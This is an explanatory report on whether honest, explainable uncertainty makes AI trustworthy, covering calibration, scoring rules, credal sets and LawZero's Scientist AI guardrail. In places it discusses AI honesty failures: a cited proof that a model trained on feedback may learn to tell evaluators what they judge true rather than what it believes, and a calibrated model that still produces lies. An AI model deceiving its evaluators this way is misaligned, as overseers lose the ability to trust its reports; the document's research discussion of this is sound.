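# Is honest, explainable uncertainty enough to make AI trustworthy?

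## What honest and explainable uncertainty means, and what would make it sufficient

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how much confidence a system should assign to its predictions and how it should express that confidence. Meteorologists were already looking for a fair way to grade probability forecasts in 1950, and researchers now apply the same statistical ideas to medical classifiers, self-driving cars and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some of these researchers argue that an AI system that reports its uncertainty honestly and can explain the reasons for it is therefore safer and more trustworthy. Critics answer that such a system can still cause harm. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean, so it helps to define them using a single case.

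A system that reads eye scans for signs of retinal disease might display "70% likely, and I have seen few patients like this" for one patient. Clinicians seldom get the second half of such a message. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes a radiologist as saying, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

### Where the doubt comes from

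The message leaves a 30% chance that the patient is healthy. Some of that doubt may be aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice), which comes from chance in the world and which more data would not remove. Two patients with identical scans, for example, can turn out differently. The rest is epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge), which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more data or information. "I have seen few patients like this" is a report of epistemic uncertainty. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the two kinds with a coin toss and a deck of cards. Nobody can improve on even odds for a fair coin. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the deck is standard, but if the deck is unknown and might hold jokers or duplicates, that figure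 is partly a guess, and each card drawn reduces the guesswork.

A doctor would want to know whether a system's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, aleatoric uncertainty requires managing a risk that will not go away, while epistemic uncertainty requires more data, an expert's opinion or no automated decision. Yet most clinical systems combine both into one confidence score.

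The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss is predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the classification depends on the model being used. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring an extra feature can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Missing information of this kind is common in clinics. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey of 32 American primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations lacked some clinical information. If a blood test is missing, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that can use only the existing record, but epistemic for a doctor who can order the test.

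More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty; it depends on where the data come from. Young (2026) proves this with a simple example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. The model must predict the label in a second region, which is set by a single hidden flip of a fair coin. No amount of training data carries any information about that hidden flip, but one observation from the second region reveals it. By the same logic, an eye-scan system trained only on adults could be trained on another million adults without reducing its uncertainty about a child.

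Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that predicts disease with certainty and one that predicts health with certainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, observes that this learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by disagreement between the models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on predictive uncertainty, cites experiments in which measures of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic measures did, although epistemic measures are supposed to be the ones that detect them. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful for describing the patient, but they are a less reliable basis for a numerical score shown to users.

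### Calibration and scoring

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on roughly 70% of those days. Calibration can therefore be judged only over many predictions, because a single patient either has the disease or does not.

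The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over the groups b. N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of those that were right, and conf_b is their mean stated confidence. If a system makes ten predictions at 0.7 and seven are right, the ECE is 0; if only four are right, it is |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.3. If the system instead makes five predictions at 0.9 and five at 0.6, and three in each group are right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

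A system can have a low ECE and still give doctors poor probabilities. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists seven drawbacks of ECE, some of which apply directly to the eye clinic. If seven in ten of the patients referred there have the disease, a program that ignored the scans and displayed 70% for everybody would have an ECE of zero. Errors in small probabilities also have little effect on ECE. A system that gives a complication a probability of 0.001 when the true frequency is 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. Lane also notes that overconfidence about one group can cancel underconfidence about another. Suppose 100 patients are each given a 70% probability, and 90 are of a familiar type and 10 of an unfamiliar one. If 67 of the familiar patients and 3 of the unfamiliar ones have the disease, calibration looks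 perfect, though the right figure for the unfamiliar ten was 30%. For those ten, the note "few patients like this" is more useful to the doctor than the 70% displayed with it.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Brier introduced it in 1950 as a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". It was an early proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by stating its real probability. The proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability the forecaster actually holds. The score it expects from stating p is

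q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p = q. With q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for an inflated report of 0.9. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, contrasts this score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting more heavily on near-certainties without forecasting any better.

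The result does not require q to be correct, so the rule rewards honest reporting whether the estimate is good or bad. The result also assumes that the forecaster's only goal is a good score.

The Brier score does penalize the program that ignores the scans. *PredictaBoard* (2025) explains that the score combines calibration with how well the forecasts separate the cases. Displaying 70% for everyone scores 0.21, while a system that separated sick from healthy perfectly would score 0, yet both have an ECE of zero. When a model is weak at separating cases, an ability usually called discrimination, withholding its doubtful answers also discards many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. To reduce that rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to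 discard 52% of its correct ones.

### Calibrated, honest, explainable

A system is calibrated if the probabilities it gives are right on average, honest if what it reports matches its own estimate, and explainable if a person can see why it is uncertain. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Suppose the eye-scan system accurately estimates a 95% risk for half the patients and 45% for the other half, but displays 70% for all of them. The displayed figures are calibrated, but they don't show its separate estimates or give a reason for the uncertainty. Now suppose the system is used at a hospital with a different scanner, where it estimates and displays 90% for a group of patients, but only 60% of them turn out to have the disease. That report is honest, but neither calibrated nor explained. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this sort "honest mistakes".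 Finally, suppose the vendor caps every displayed risk at 50% to avoid alarming anyone, but the screen still marks the blurred patch of the scan that causes the doubt. The doctor can see the reason for the doubt, but the displayed number matches neither the system's estimate nor the actual rate of disease.

The literature does not keep these terms distinct. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) uses "calibrated" for a report that equals the reporter's own probability, which is what this report calls honesty. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", but allow that an honest system can be mistaken. "Faithful" also varies in meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), it means that a model's wording matches its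 internal confidence, while in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), it means that the truth, once known, causes little surprise.

Honesty is the hardest of the three to check, because it requires some measure of what the model believes to compare with what it reports. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) obtains a model's belief by asking again without pressure, then compares the model's statement with that belief to measure honesty and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy. Yona and colleagues use consistency instead, treating a model as confident if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. Where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined". Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that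 no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A system that has learned to give the answers its evaluators would judge true earns the same marks in training as one that reports what it believes.

Research on explaining uncertainty is newer than research on explaining predictions. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) defines an uncertainty explanation as a set of scores showing how much each input feature adds to the model's uncertainty. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested several ways of producing such scores and concluded that no one metric is enough to judge their quality. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes a simpler approach, similar to the eye clinic's message, in which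 a system with high epistemic uncertainty offers no feature scores and gives the model's lack of training as the explanation. That seems right for the rare patient, but it doesn't tell the doctor what makes the patient rare.

### The policy argument

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2024) propose machine learning systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot could display a confidence score beside each answer, and a self-driving car could sound an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle. Such a system would be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. In their retinal scan example, a doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, even though a plain classifier would label both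 healthy.

The brief identifies distribution shift, the difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use, as the main obstacle. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco, for example, has probably never encountered snow. Its engineers can foresee a Boston winter, but many other changes are unforeseeable. Ordinary classifier scores are a poor guide to uncertainty, because training aims at correct answers more than at calibrated probabilities. The scores must also add up to one over the available options, so a program that reads zip codes has to classify even a squashed bug as a digit.

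Each method Rudner and Toner review has a weakness. Developers can train a model to report high uncertainty on a sample of unusual inputs, but the sample will not cover a new hospital's equipment. They can also train several models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but the models may all make the same mistake. Conformal prediction gives a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the answer, but only if the data in use resemble the training data. Bayesian inference treats every parameter of the model as uncertain, but doing this exactly takes too much computation for a modern neural network, and approximations lose the guarantee. Rudner and Toner conclude that these methods work in most settings and can add "an additional safety layer", but that none is a complete solution and their use must not create a false sense of confidence.

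### Five links

The word "harmless" assumes a good deal. An alarm in a car prevents nothing until somebody brakes. Between a system's ignorance and a patient's safety there are five links, and the claim that honest, explainable uncertainty is sufficient needs all of them:

1. The system represents its ignorance as well as its best guess. A lone 0.7 does not separate a well-studied 70% from a shot in the dark, which is why some researchers replace the single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set.
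2. It reports that state as it is, without rounding it up to please or down to reassure.
3. It explains the doubt well enough for the doctor to tell a blurred scan from an unfamiliar kind of patient.
4. Someone, or some program, decides what to do, weighing the 70% against the costs of treating a healthy eye and neglecting a sick one.
5. The doctor or the system acts on that decision.

Honesty and explanation cover the second and third links and depend on the first. Deciding and acting are the remaining two, and a system can fail at either even when the first three hold. If each link held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. Some uses don't need every link, though. A guardrail that blocks an action when its predicted risk of harm is too high can work from that number alone, without anyone reading an explanation.

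### Who claims what

A condition is necessary for trustworthiness if no system can be trustworthy without it, helpful if it makes trustworthiness more likely, and sufficient if nothing else is needed. Proponents of uncertainty often blur these distinctions, but most claim that it is necessary. Manchingal and colleagues use the word "essential" in their title. Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, calls a prediction "meaningless without a measure of its uncertainty". Yona and colleagues consider a language model's awareness of its own uncertainty essential to its trustworthiness, and a complement to knowing more facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes calibration as "necessary but not sufficient". Rudner and Toner claim only that uncertainty is helpful, as a safety layer, which is the most modest of these claims and the easiest to defend.

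Fewer sources argue that honest, explainable uncertainty is sufficient. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* comes close when it asserts that requiring evidence of calibration "ensures" dependable guidance for safe decisions, but calibration is only the first of its requirements. The most serious attempt is by Bengio and colleagues, who argue for Scientist AI, a system designed to estimate how probable statements are and to have no goals of its own. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous when it operates behind a guardrail. The guardrail supplies the fourth link, so even this argument relies on more than honesty. Their guarantee also excludes deliberate misuse and harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Those mistakes could easily include a wrong diagnosis for a patient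 unlike any the system has seen.

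## Representing ignorance with sets of probabilities

A system can report its ignorance only if it represents that ignorance internally. Manchingal and colleagues, a group centred on Oxford Brookes University, argue that a single probability distribution cannot represent ignorance, however well calibrated it is. They call their alternative epistemic AI. Such a system starts from complete ignorance of its task and becomes less ignorant as it receives evidence. Its output is a "second-order" measure, which expresses uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

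### The unknown deck

Manchingal and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown deck of cards. A person who must give a single probability of drawing the ace of spades from it might well say 1 in 52, because no card seems more likely than another. They would give the same answer for a standard deck, but based on very different knowledge.

A credal set distinguishes the two cases by giving a range of probabilities. For the standard deck, the lowest and highest probabilities of drawing an ace of spades are both 1/52. If we know only that the other deck has 52 cards and at most four aces of spades, the range runs from 0 to 4/52, or about 0.077.

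The position paper mainly criticizes Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, the probabilities someone must choose before seeing any data. Manchingal and colleagues object that an arbitrary choice can bias learning for a long time when data are scarce. They also object that because probabilities must add up, evidence for "a spade or a club" has to be divided between the two suits even if it favours neither. Their third objection is that supposedly neutral priors, such as the one devised by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, change with the way a problem is parameterized. This is true of flat priors, since if all side lengths of a square are equally probable, all areas are not. But Jeffreys's prior is a poor example because he designed it to avoid this problem.

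### Inside a random-set network

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, turned the idea into an image classifier. They explain its mathematics with a die. If someone covers faces 1 and 2, an observer learns only that the result was "1 or 2" when either comes up. A third of the probability belongs to that pair, and the observer can't tell from the result how to divide it between the two faces.

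A random-set network likewise assigns probability, here called mass, to groups of answers as well as to single ones. The paper's example has three classes, which might be cat, dog and truck. "Cat" has a mass of 0.5, "truck" has 0.1, and the group "cat or dog" has the remaining 0.4. The lower probability of a class is the mass on that class alone. The upper probability is that mass plus the mass of every group that contains the class.

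| Class | Lower probability | Upper probability | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The credal set contains every distribution within these bounds. Truck always has a probability of 0.1, cat has anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and dog gets the rest. The width of the interval for the most likely class, here 0.4, measures epistemic uncertainty.

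The last column collapses the set to one distribution. Philippe Smets, who worked on the theory of belief functions, proposed this "pignistic" probability (from the Latin *pignus*, a stake) for making decisions. It divides each group's mass equally among the group's members:

BetP(c) = Σ m(A) / |A|

The sum is over the groups A that contain class c, where m(A) is the mass of A and |A| is the number of classes in it. Cat therefore gets 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7, which is also its probability at the centre of mass of the credal set. An ordinary network might output the same probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but without intervals around them.

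Building and using such a network takes four steps:

1. The developers choose the groups. Ten classes have 1,024 possible subsets and a thousand classes have far too many to list. The developers therefore run the training images through an existing network, fit an ellipsoid around each class's cluster of features, and keep the groups whose ellipsoids overlap most. They kept 20 groups for ten classes and 3,000 for a thousand.
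2. They train the network to output a belief in each group, meaning the total mass inside it. The target is 1 for every group that contains the correct class and 0 for the others, with a penalty for impossible masses.
3. For a new image, subtraction recovers the masses. A belief of 0.9 in "cat or dog", less 0.5 for cat and 0 for dog, leaves 0.4 for the pair.
4. The masses give the bounds and the pignistic probabilities, and the class with the highest pignistic probability becomes the prediction.

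Because of the second step, training favours beliefs that behave like ordinary probabilities. The loss is a proper scoring rule for each group, so its expected value is best when the belief in a group equals the real probability that the answer is in it. These beliefs add up, so "cat or dog" gets the sum of cat and dog, and no mass is left for the pair. With enough data, the intervals for familiar images should therefore narrow to single values, as they ought to if ignorance has gone. But no training example has a wide interval as its target, so experiments are needed to show whether the intervals widen on unfamiliar images.

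### The image tests

Manchingal and colleagues compared their network with two Bayesian approximations, two ensembles and an ordinary network, all built on the ResNet50 architecture. They trained models on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has over a million training images in a thousand classes. To test the models on unfamiliar data, they gave the CIFAR-10 models photographs of house numbers and of natural and urban scenes. They gave the ImageNet models ImageNet-O, which has images of objects outside the thousand classes, chosen to be hard to recognize as unfamiliar.

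The detection columns below give the AUROC. If every familiar image is paired with every unfamiliar one, the AUROC is the percentage of pairs in which the unfamiliar image gets the higher uncertainty. Random guessing would score 50.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | Detecting house numbers | Detecting scenes | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet ECE | Detecting ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
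| Random-set network | 93.5 | 0.0484 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 79.9 | 0.142 | 60.4 |
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 92.7 | 0.0482 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 78.8 | 0.194 | 55.4 |
| Epistemic neural network (ensemble) | 91.6 | 0.0556 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 0.596 | 54.7 |
| Bayesian, Laplace | 90.0 | 0.0585 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 0.581 | 41.1 |
| Bayesian, function-space | 80.3 | 0.0521 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 62.6 | 0.389 | 50.6 |
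| Ordinary network | 92.1 | 0.0669 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 78.6 | 0.400 | 54.3 |

The random-set network has the best accuracy and detection scores in every column. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 is level with the deep ensemble's, although the paper's text describes it as the lowest. On ImageNet its calibration is clearly better than its rivals', but its confidence and accuracy still differ by 14 percentage points on average. When a familiar image is paired with one from ImageNet-O, the network is more uncertain about the familiar image in about four pairs out of ten.

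Surprisingly, both Bayesian methods do worse than an ordinary network with no special treatment of uncertainty, on accuracy and on every detection test. The researchers trained all the models with the same settings instead of tuning each one separately. They defend this as fair but note that results may differ from those in the original papers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each method works with those settings.

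A bigger problem with using these results to show that a single distribution is inadequate is that the random-set network's detection scores are themselves computed from one. They measure the entropy, or spread, of its pignistic probabilities, which are the single distribution left after the set is collapsed. The results are therefore better evidence for the training method than for using sets of probabilities.

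Interval widths are a more direct test of the set. They averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10, 0.260 on house numbers and 0.587 on scenes, so the intervals widened when the images were clearly unlike CIFAR-10. But the average barely differed between ImageNet (0.238) and ImageNet-O (0.272), with a standard deviation of about 0.27 for both. A dangerous scan in an eye clinic will probably be more like the ImageNet-O case, because it will still look like an eye.

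None of these tests includes an action or penalises mistakes. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the same programme, describes the aim as models that "refrain from overconfident decisions when uncertainty is high". In the image paper, the researchers slightly altered two handwritten digits to deceive the classifiers. An ordinary network misread them with 99% and 97% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence was 33% and 48%. But lower confidence does not make a system refrain from a decision until someone sets the threshold below which it should.

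### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can distinguish a standard deck from a conjuror's deck without a credal set. Suppose the conjuror's deck holds 52 copies of an unknown card. If every card is equally likely to be the repeated one, the chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 for both decks. But if someone draws the ace of spades, puts it back and shuffles, the chance of drawing it again is still 1 in 52 for the standard deck and 1 for the conjuror's. The Bayesian's ignorance is represented in the probabilities assigned to the possible decks, which can't be recovered from the probability of the first draw alone.

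This is a simple hierarchical model, which puts probabilities on other probabilities. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) presents such models and credal sets as alternative second-order representations. Manchingal and colleagues concede that hierarchical models can represent epistemic uncertainty and might answer some of their objections. They still object, mainly to how much computation these models need, but they do not want to abandon Bayesian methods. Their case is strong against systems that output only one number, but much weaker against Bayesian reasoning in general.

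The equal weighting of the 52 possible decks remains in dispute, because nobody had any evidence for it. A credal set with no weights on the decks would give only a range of 0 to 1 for the chance of drawing the ace, which is honest but almost useless for placing a bet.

Bayesians also appeal to coherence. Someone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can end up accepting a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens. Sets of probabilities can also avoid this guaranteed loss. Troffaes (2018) explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the lower bound acts as the highest price at which a person would buy a bet, and the upper bound as the lowest price at which they would sell it. The person avoids a guaranteed loss as long as at least one probability distribution satisfies all the bounds. Between the two prices, however, they neither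 buy nor sell.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) offer a Bayesian measure of ignorance that depends on the decision being made. The decision maker first states how bad each mistake would be, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. That expected loss is the uncertainty, and its reducible part is the amount by which new data should lower it. They also warn that an action can be optimal by this standard and still turn out badly, because the expected loss is calculated from the decision maker's beliefs, which may be wrong.

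### One interval, opposite actions

Suppose a machine's probability of failure, p, is somewhere between 0.02 and 0.30. Stopping the machine means a loss of 1, and a failure means a loss of 4. Running it has an expected loss of 4p, so its operator should stop it when p is above 0.25. A single probability would be enough to decide, but this interval includes values on both sides of 0.25. Troffaes compares several rules for such cases, and they give different answers here.

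| Rule | How it works in this case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Γ-maximin) | Compares the highest expected costs: 1.20 for running, 1 for stopping | Stop |
| Best case (Γ-maximax) | Compares the lowest expected costs: 0.08 for running, 1 for stopping | Run |
| Pignistic probability | Uses the midpoint, 0.16, which makes the cost of running 0.64 | Run |
| E-admissibility | Keeps any action that is best for at least one probability in the set | Either |
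| Maximality | Rejects an action only if another is better for every probability in the set | Either |
| Interval dominance | Rejects an action only if its lowest cost is above another's highest | Either |

The operator has admitted the same ignorance in every row. The interval doesn't determine whether to be cautious, so the rule has to come from the operator's attitude to risk, a regulator, or the people who would suffer from a failure.

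Acting on the midpoint also loses the information about ignorance that the deck of cards was meant to preserve, because an operator who knew that the probability was exactly 0.16 would act the same way. The worst-case rule does respond to ignorance, but it uses only the top of the interval, so it treats 0.02 to 0.30 the same as 0.29 to 0.30.

A Bayesian who considers every value in the interval equally likely would also run the machine, and could calculate what an inspection is worth. Learning the exact probability would change the decision only if that probability were above 0.25, and the chance of this is 0.05/0.28, or about 18%. Stopping would then save 0.1 on average, so the inspection is worth about 0.018. This calculation depends on the equal weights, which defenders of credal sets reject.

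The rules can conflict more sharply when there are more options. In Troffaes's example, a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%, and a gambler must choose one of six bets. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens. Yet for every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff, so E-admissibility rejects the safe bet, while maximality allows it. Troffaes does not say which rule is best. Troffaes's paper and the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) both cite an argument by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld for preferring E-admissibility to the worst-case rule when decisions are made in sequence. According to *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), people often pick whichever combination of model and rule they know or can compute most easily.

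Even rewarding an honest report requires a decision rule. For single probabilities, the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect the best score only if they report honestly. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for sets of probabilities, adding to several earlier impossibility results. Suppose one forecaster believes that the chance of rain is exactly 60% and another believes that it is between 50% and 70%. An honest report must do at least as well as any other under every probability that the forecaster considers possible. Both consider 60% possible, so at 60% each report must score at least as well as the other, and they tie. By the same argument, "between 0% and 100%" ties with every precise forecast, so a forecaster can always claim total ignorance without expecting a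 worse score.

Singh and colleagues avoid this result by having the person who will use the forecast tell the forecaster beforehand how the decision will combine the probabilities in the set, perhaps by averaging them or taking the worst case. The user then pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. This removes any reason to lie, but a false report can sometimes earn as much as a true one. To make the truth strictly better, the user must draw the combining rule at random after the report, with odds the forecaster knows.

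### Remaining difficulties and language models

In their position paper, Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that their programme still faces problems, including the computation it requires. Describing a credal set by its corners can take a lot of computation, because the number of corners may grow exponentially. Limiting the number of groups avoids much of this, and a random-set network takes 1.91 milliseconds per image, the same as an ordinary network. A credal ensemble takes 63 milliseconds. The paper reports 13 seconds for a conventional deep ensemble, nearly 7,000 times as long as for one network. Five networks need only about five times the computation of one, so that figure probably reflects the software more than the method.

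Researchers also have no accepted way to compare systems that output sets. Manchingal proposes a score that combines the distance between the set and the truth with a penalty for imprecision, but someone must choose how heavily to penalize imprecision. Even the size of a set is hard to define. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Chau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found geometric volume to be of limited use with more than two classes.

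Most of these methods also don't guarantee how likely their sets are to contain the truth, unless developers add conformal prediction. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) proposes a test of whether credal sets are valid in this sense. A valid set can still be uninformative, since an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability.

The last difficulty is scaling to large language models. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, adapted the random-set approach to text by having a model assign belief to sets of possible next tokens, the word fragments it builds an answer from. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, used a simpler method on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each model, they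 fine-tuned five small add-ons in different ways and used the lowest and highest of the five probabilities for each answer as bounds. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every alternative. Otherwise it presents all the answers it has not ruled out.

On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. On questions about a passage of text, they committed 31–48% of the time, but only 4–8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one. This drop is good evidence that a set of probabilities combined with a rule can make a system hold back when its information is bad.

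The researchers emphasize that their rule has no threshold to tune. It still implies a view about how harmful errors are, because on almost every question it agreed with a worst-case rule that treats a wrong answer as being as harmful as a right one is beneficial. If wrong answers were nine times as harmful, the same worst-case rule would answer only when the lower probability of being correct was at least 0.9. The threshold should therefore be different for a hospital than for a quiz app.

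Running the system takes five times as much computation as running a single model, and the tests covered only short answers. The intervals come with no guarantee, and since the five versions share one underlying model, they can all make the same mistake. Manchingal and colleagues also tried 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary instructions. One model, Gemma, committed on 97% of the harmful requests and only 38% of the ordinary ones, because its safety training had made all five versions refuse the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that no uncertainty score can be used to detect harm. The refusals were correct, but the narrow intervals showed only that the five versions agreed. The intervals would have been just as narrow if the model had had no safety training and all five versions had complied.

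## The argument that an honest predictor is a safe one

Scientist AI is designed to estimate separately how likely an answer is to cause serious harm if released, rather than infer this from an uncertainty score. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, leads the project at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. In April 2026, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety."

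Bengio and twelve co-authors set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), where they conceded that careful calibration does not by itself prevent deception. A language model that has learned exactly how often a liar writes each next word is calibrated, but it still produces lies. *The Scientist AI*, a later non-technical overview, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (a system's means of acting on the world). LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn these intuitions into formal requirements for training and derive a bound on the chance of producing a dangerous predictor.

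### From tagged text to a probability

Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word, so they pick up false claims and human motives along with facts. LawZero would use much the same text but rewrite it so that every training statement is true, a step it calls contextualization. A communication act records that somebody said something, including who, where and when. Factual syntax covers direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proved results. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) contrasts "someone claimed X is true" with "X is true". For example, a Flat Earth Society page about the Earth accelerating upward becomes a true record of what the society stated in 2025. Anything doubtful counts as a communication act, and engineers would sort whole databases this way instead of judging statements one by one.

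In politics or psychology, almost every record is a claim. So whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the predictor must also learn to estimate the probability that X is true, because the truth of X is one possible cause of the claim. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like the truth of X a latent variable.

Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. There is a 95% chance that its maker will advertise it as effective if it works, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the advertisement raises the chance that the drug works only to 23%, because the maker would probably have said the same thing even if the drug didn't work. An independent laboratory then tests the drug. It has a 90% chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If it reports success, the chance that the drug works rises to 73%.

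This kind of updating defines the training target. The predictor, Q, receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. The number should match the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior, which favours short explanations. The training objective is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every query. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior, the data and the range of allowed hypotheses completely determine its answers. It has no separate policy about what to report.

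The network can answer directly, or a component called the Explainer can first propose latent statements relevant to the query. Asked whether a patient will recover, it might propose "the drug works". Q then assigns that statement a probability of 73%, and gives recovery a probability of 90% if it is true and 50% if it is false. The answer is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 79%. The stated reason helps determine the number, whereas a current language model's written explanation may have little to do with its answer. But the average covers only what the Explainer proposes, so if it never proposes "the patient is allergic to the drug", the answer may still be 79%.

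Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. They also assume that a predictor that learns factual syntax mostly from mathematics, code and scientific data will use it correctly for questions about people. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if the predictor can't do this, he expects it to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, in effect "I don't know". That would be a safe failure, but a confident misreading is also possible.

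### The guardrail

Ordinary software, which LawZero calls the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It queries Q for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and the probability if it returns "noprediction" instead. It compares the two on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, the scaffold withholds it.

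Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system is silent and 0.5% if it answers. The excess is

ln(0.005 / 0.995) − ln(0.001 / 0.999)

= −5.293 + 6.907

≈ 1.61.

The scaffold withholds the answer at α = 1 and releases it at α = 2, though the predictor is equally honest in both cases. If silence carries a 0.1% risk, the first setting allows a risk from answering of up to about 0.27%, and the second allows up to about 0.73%. People have to decide which is acceptable, and Bengio calls this a normative choice for society that should depend on the kind of harm.

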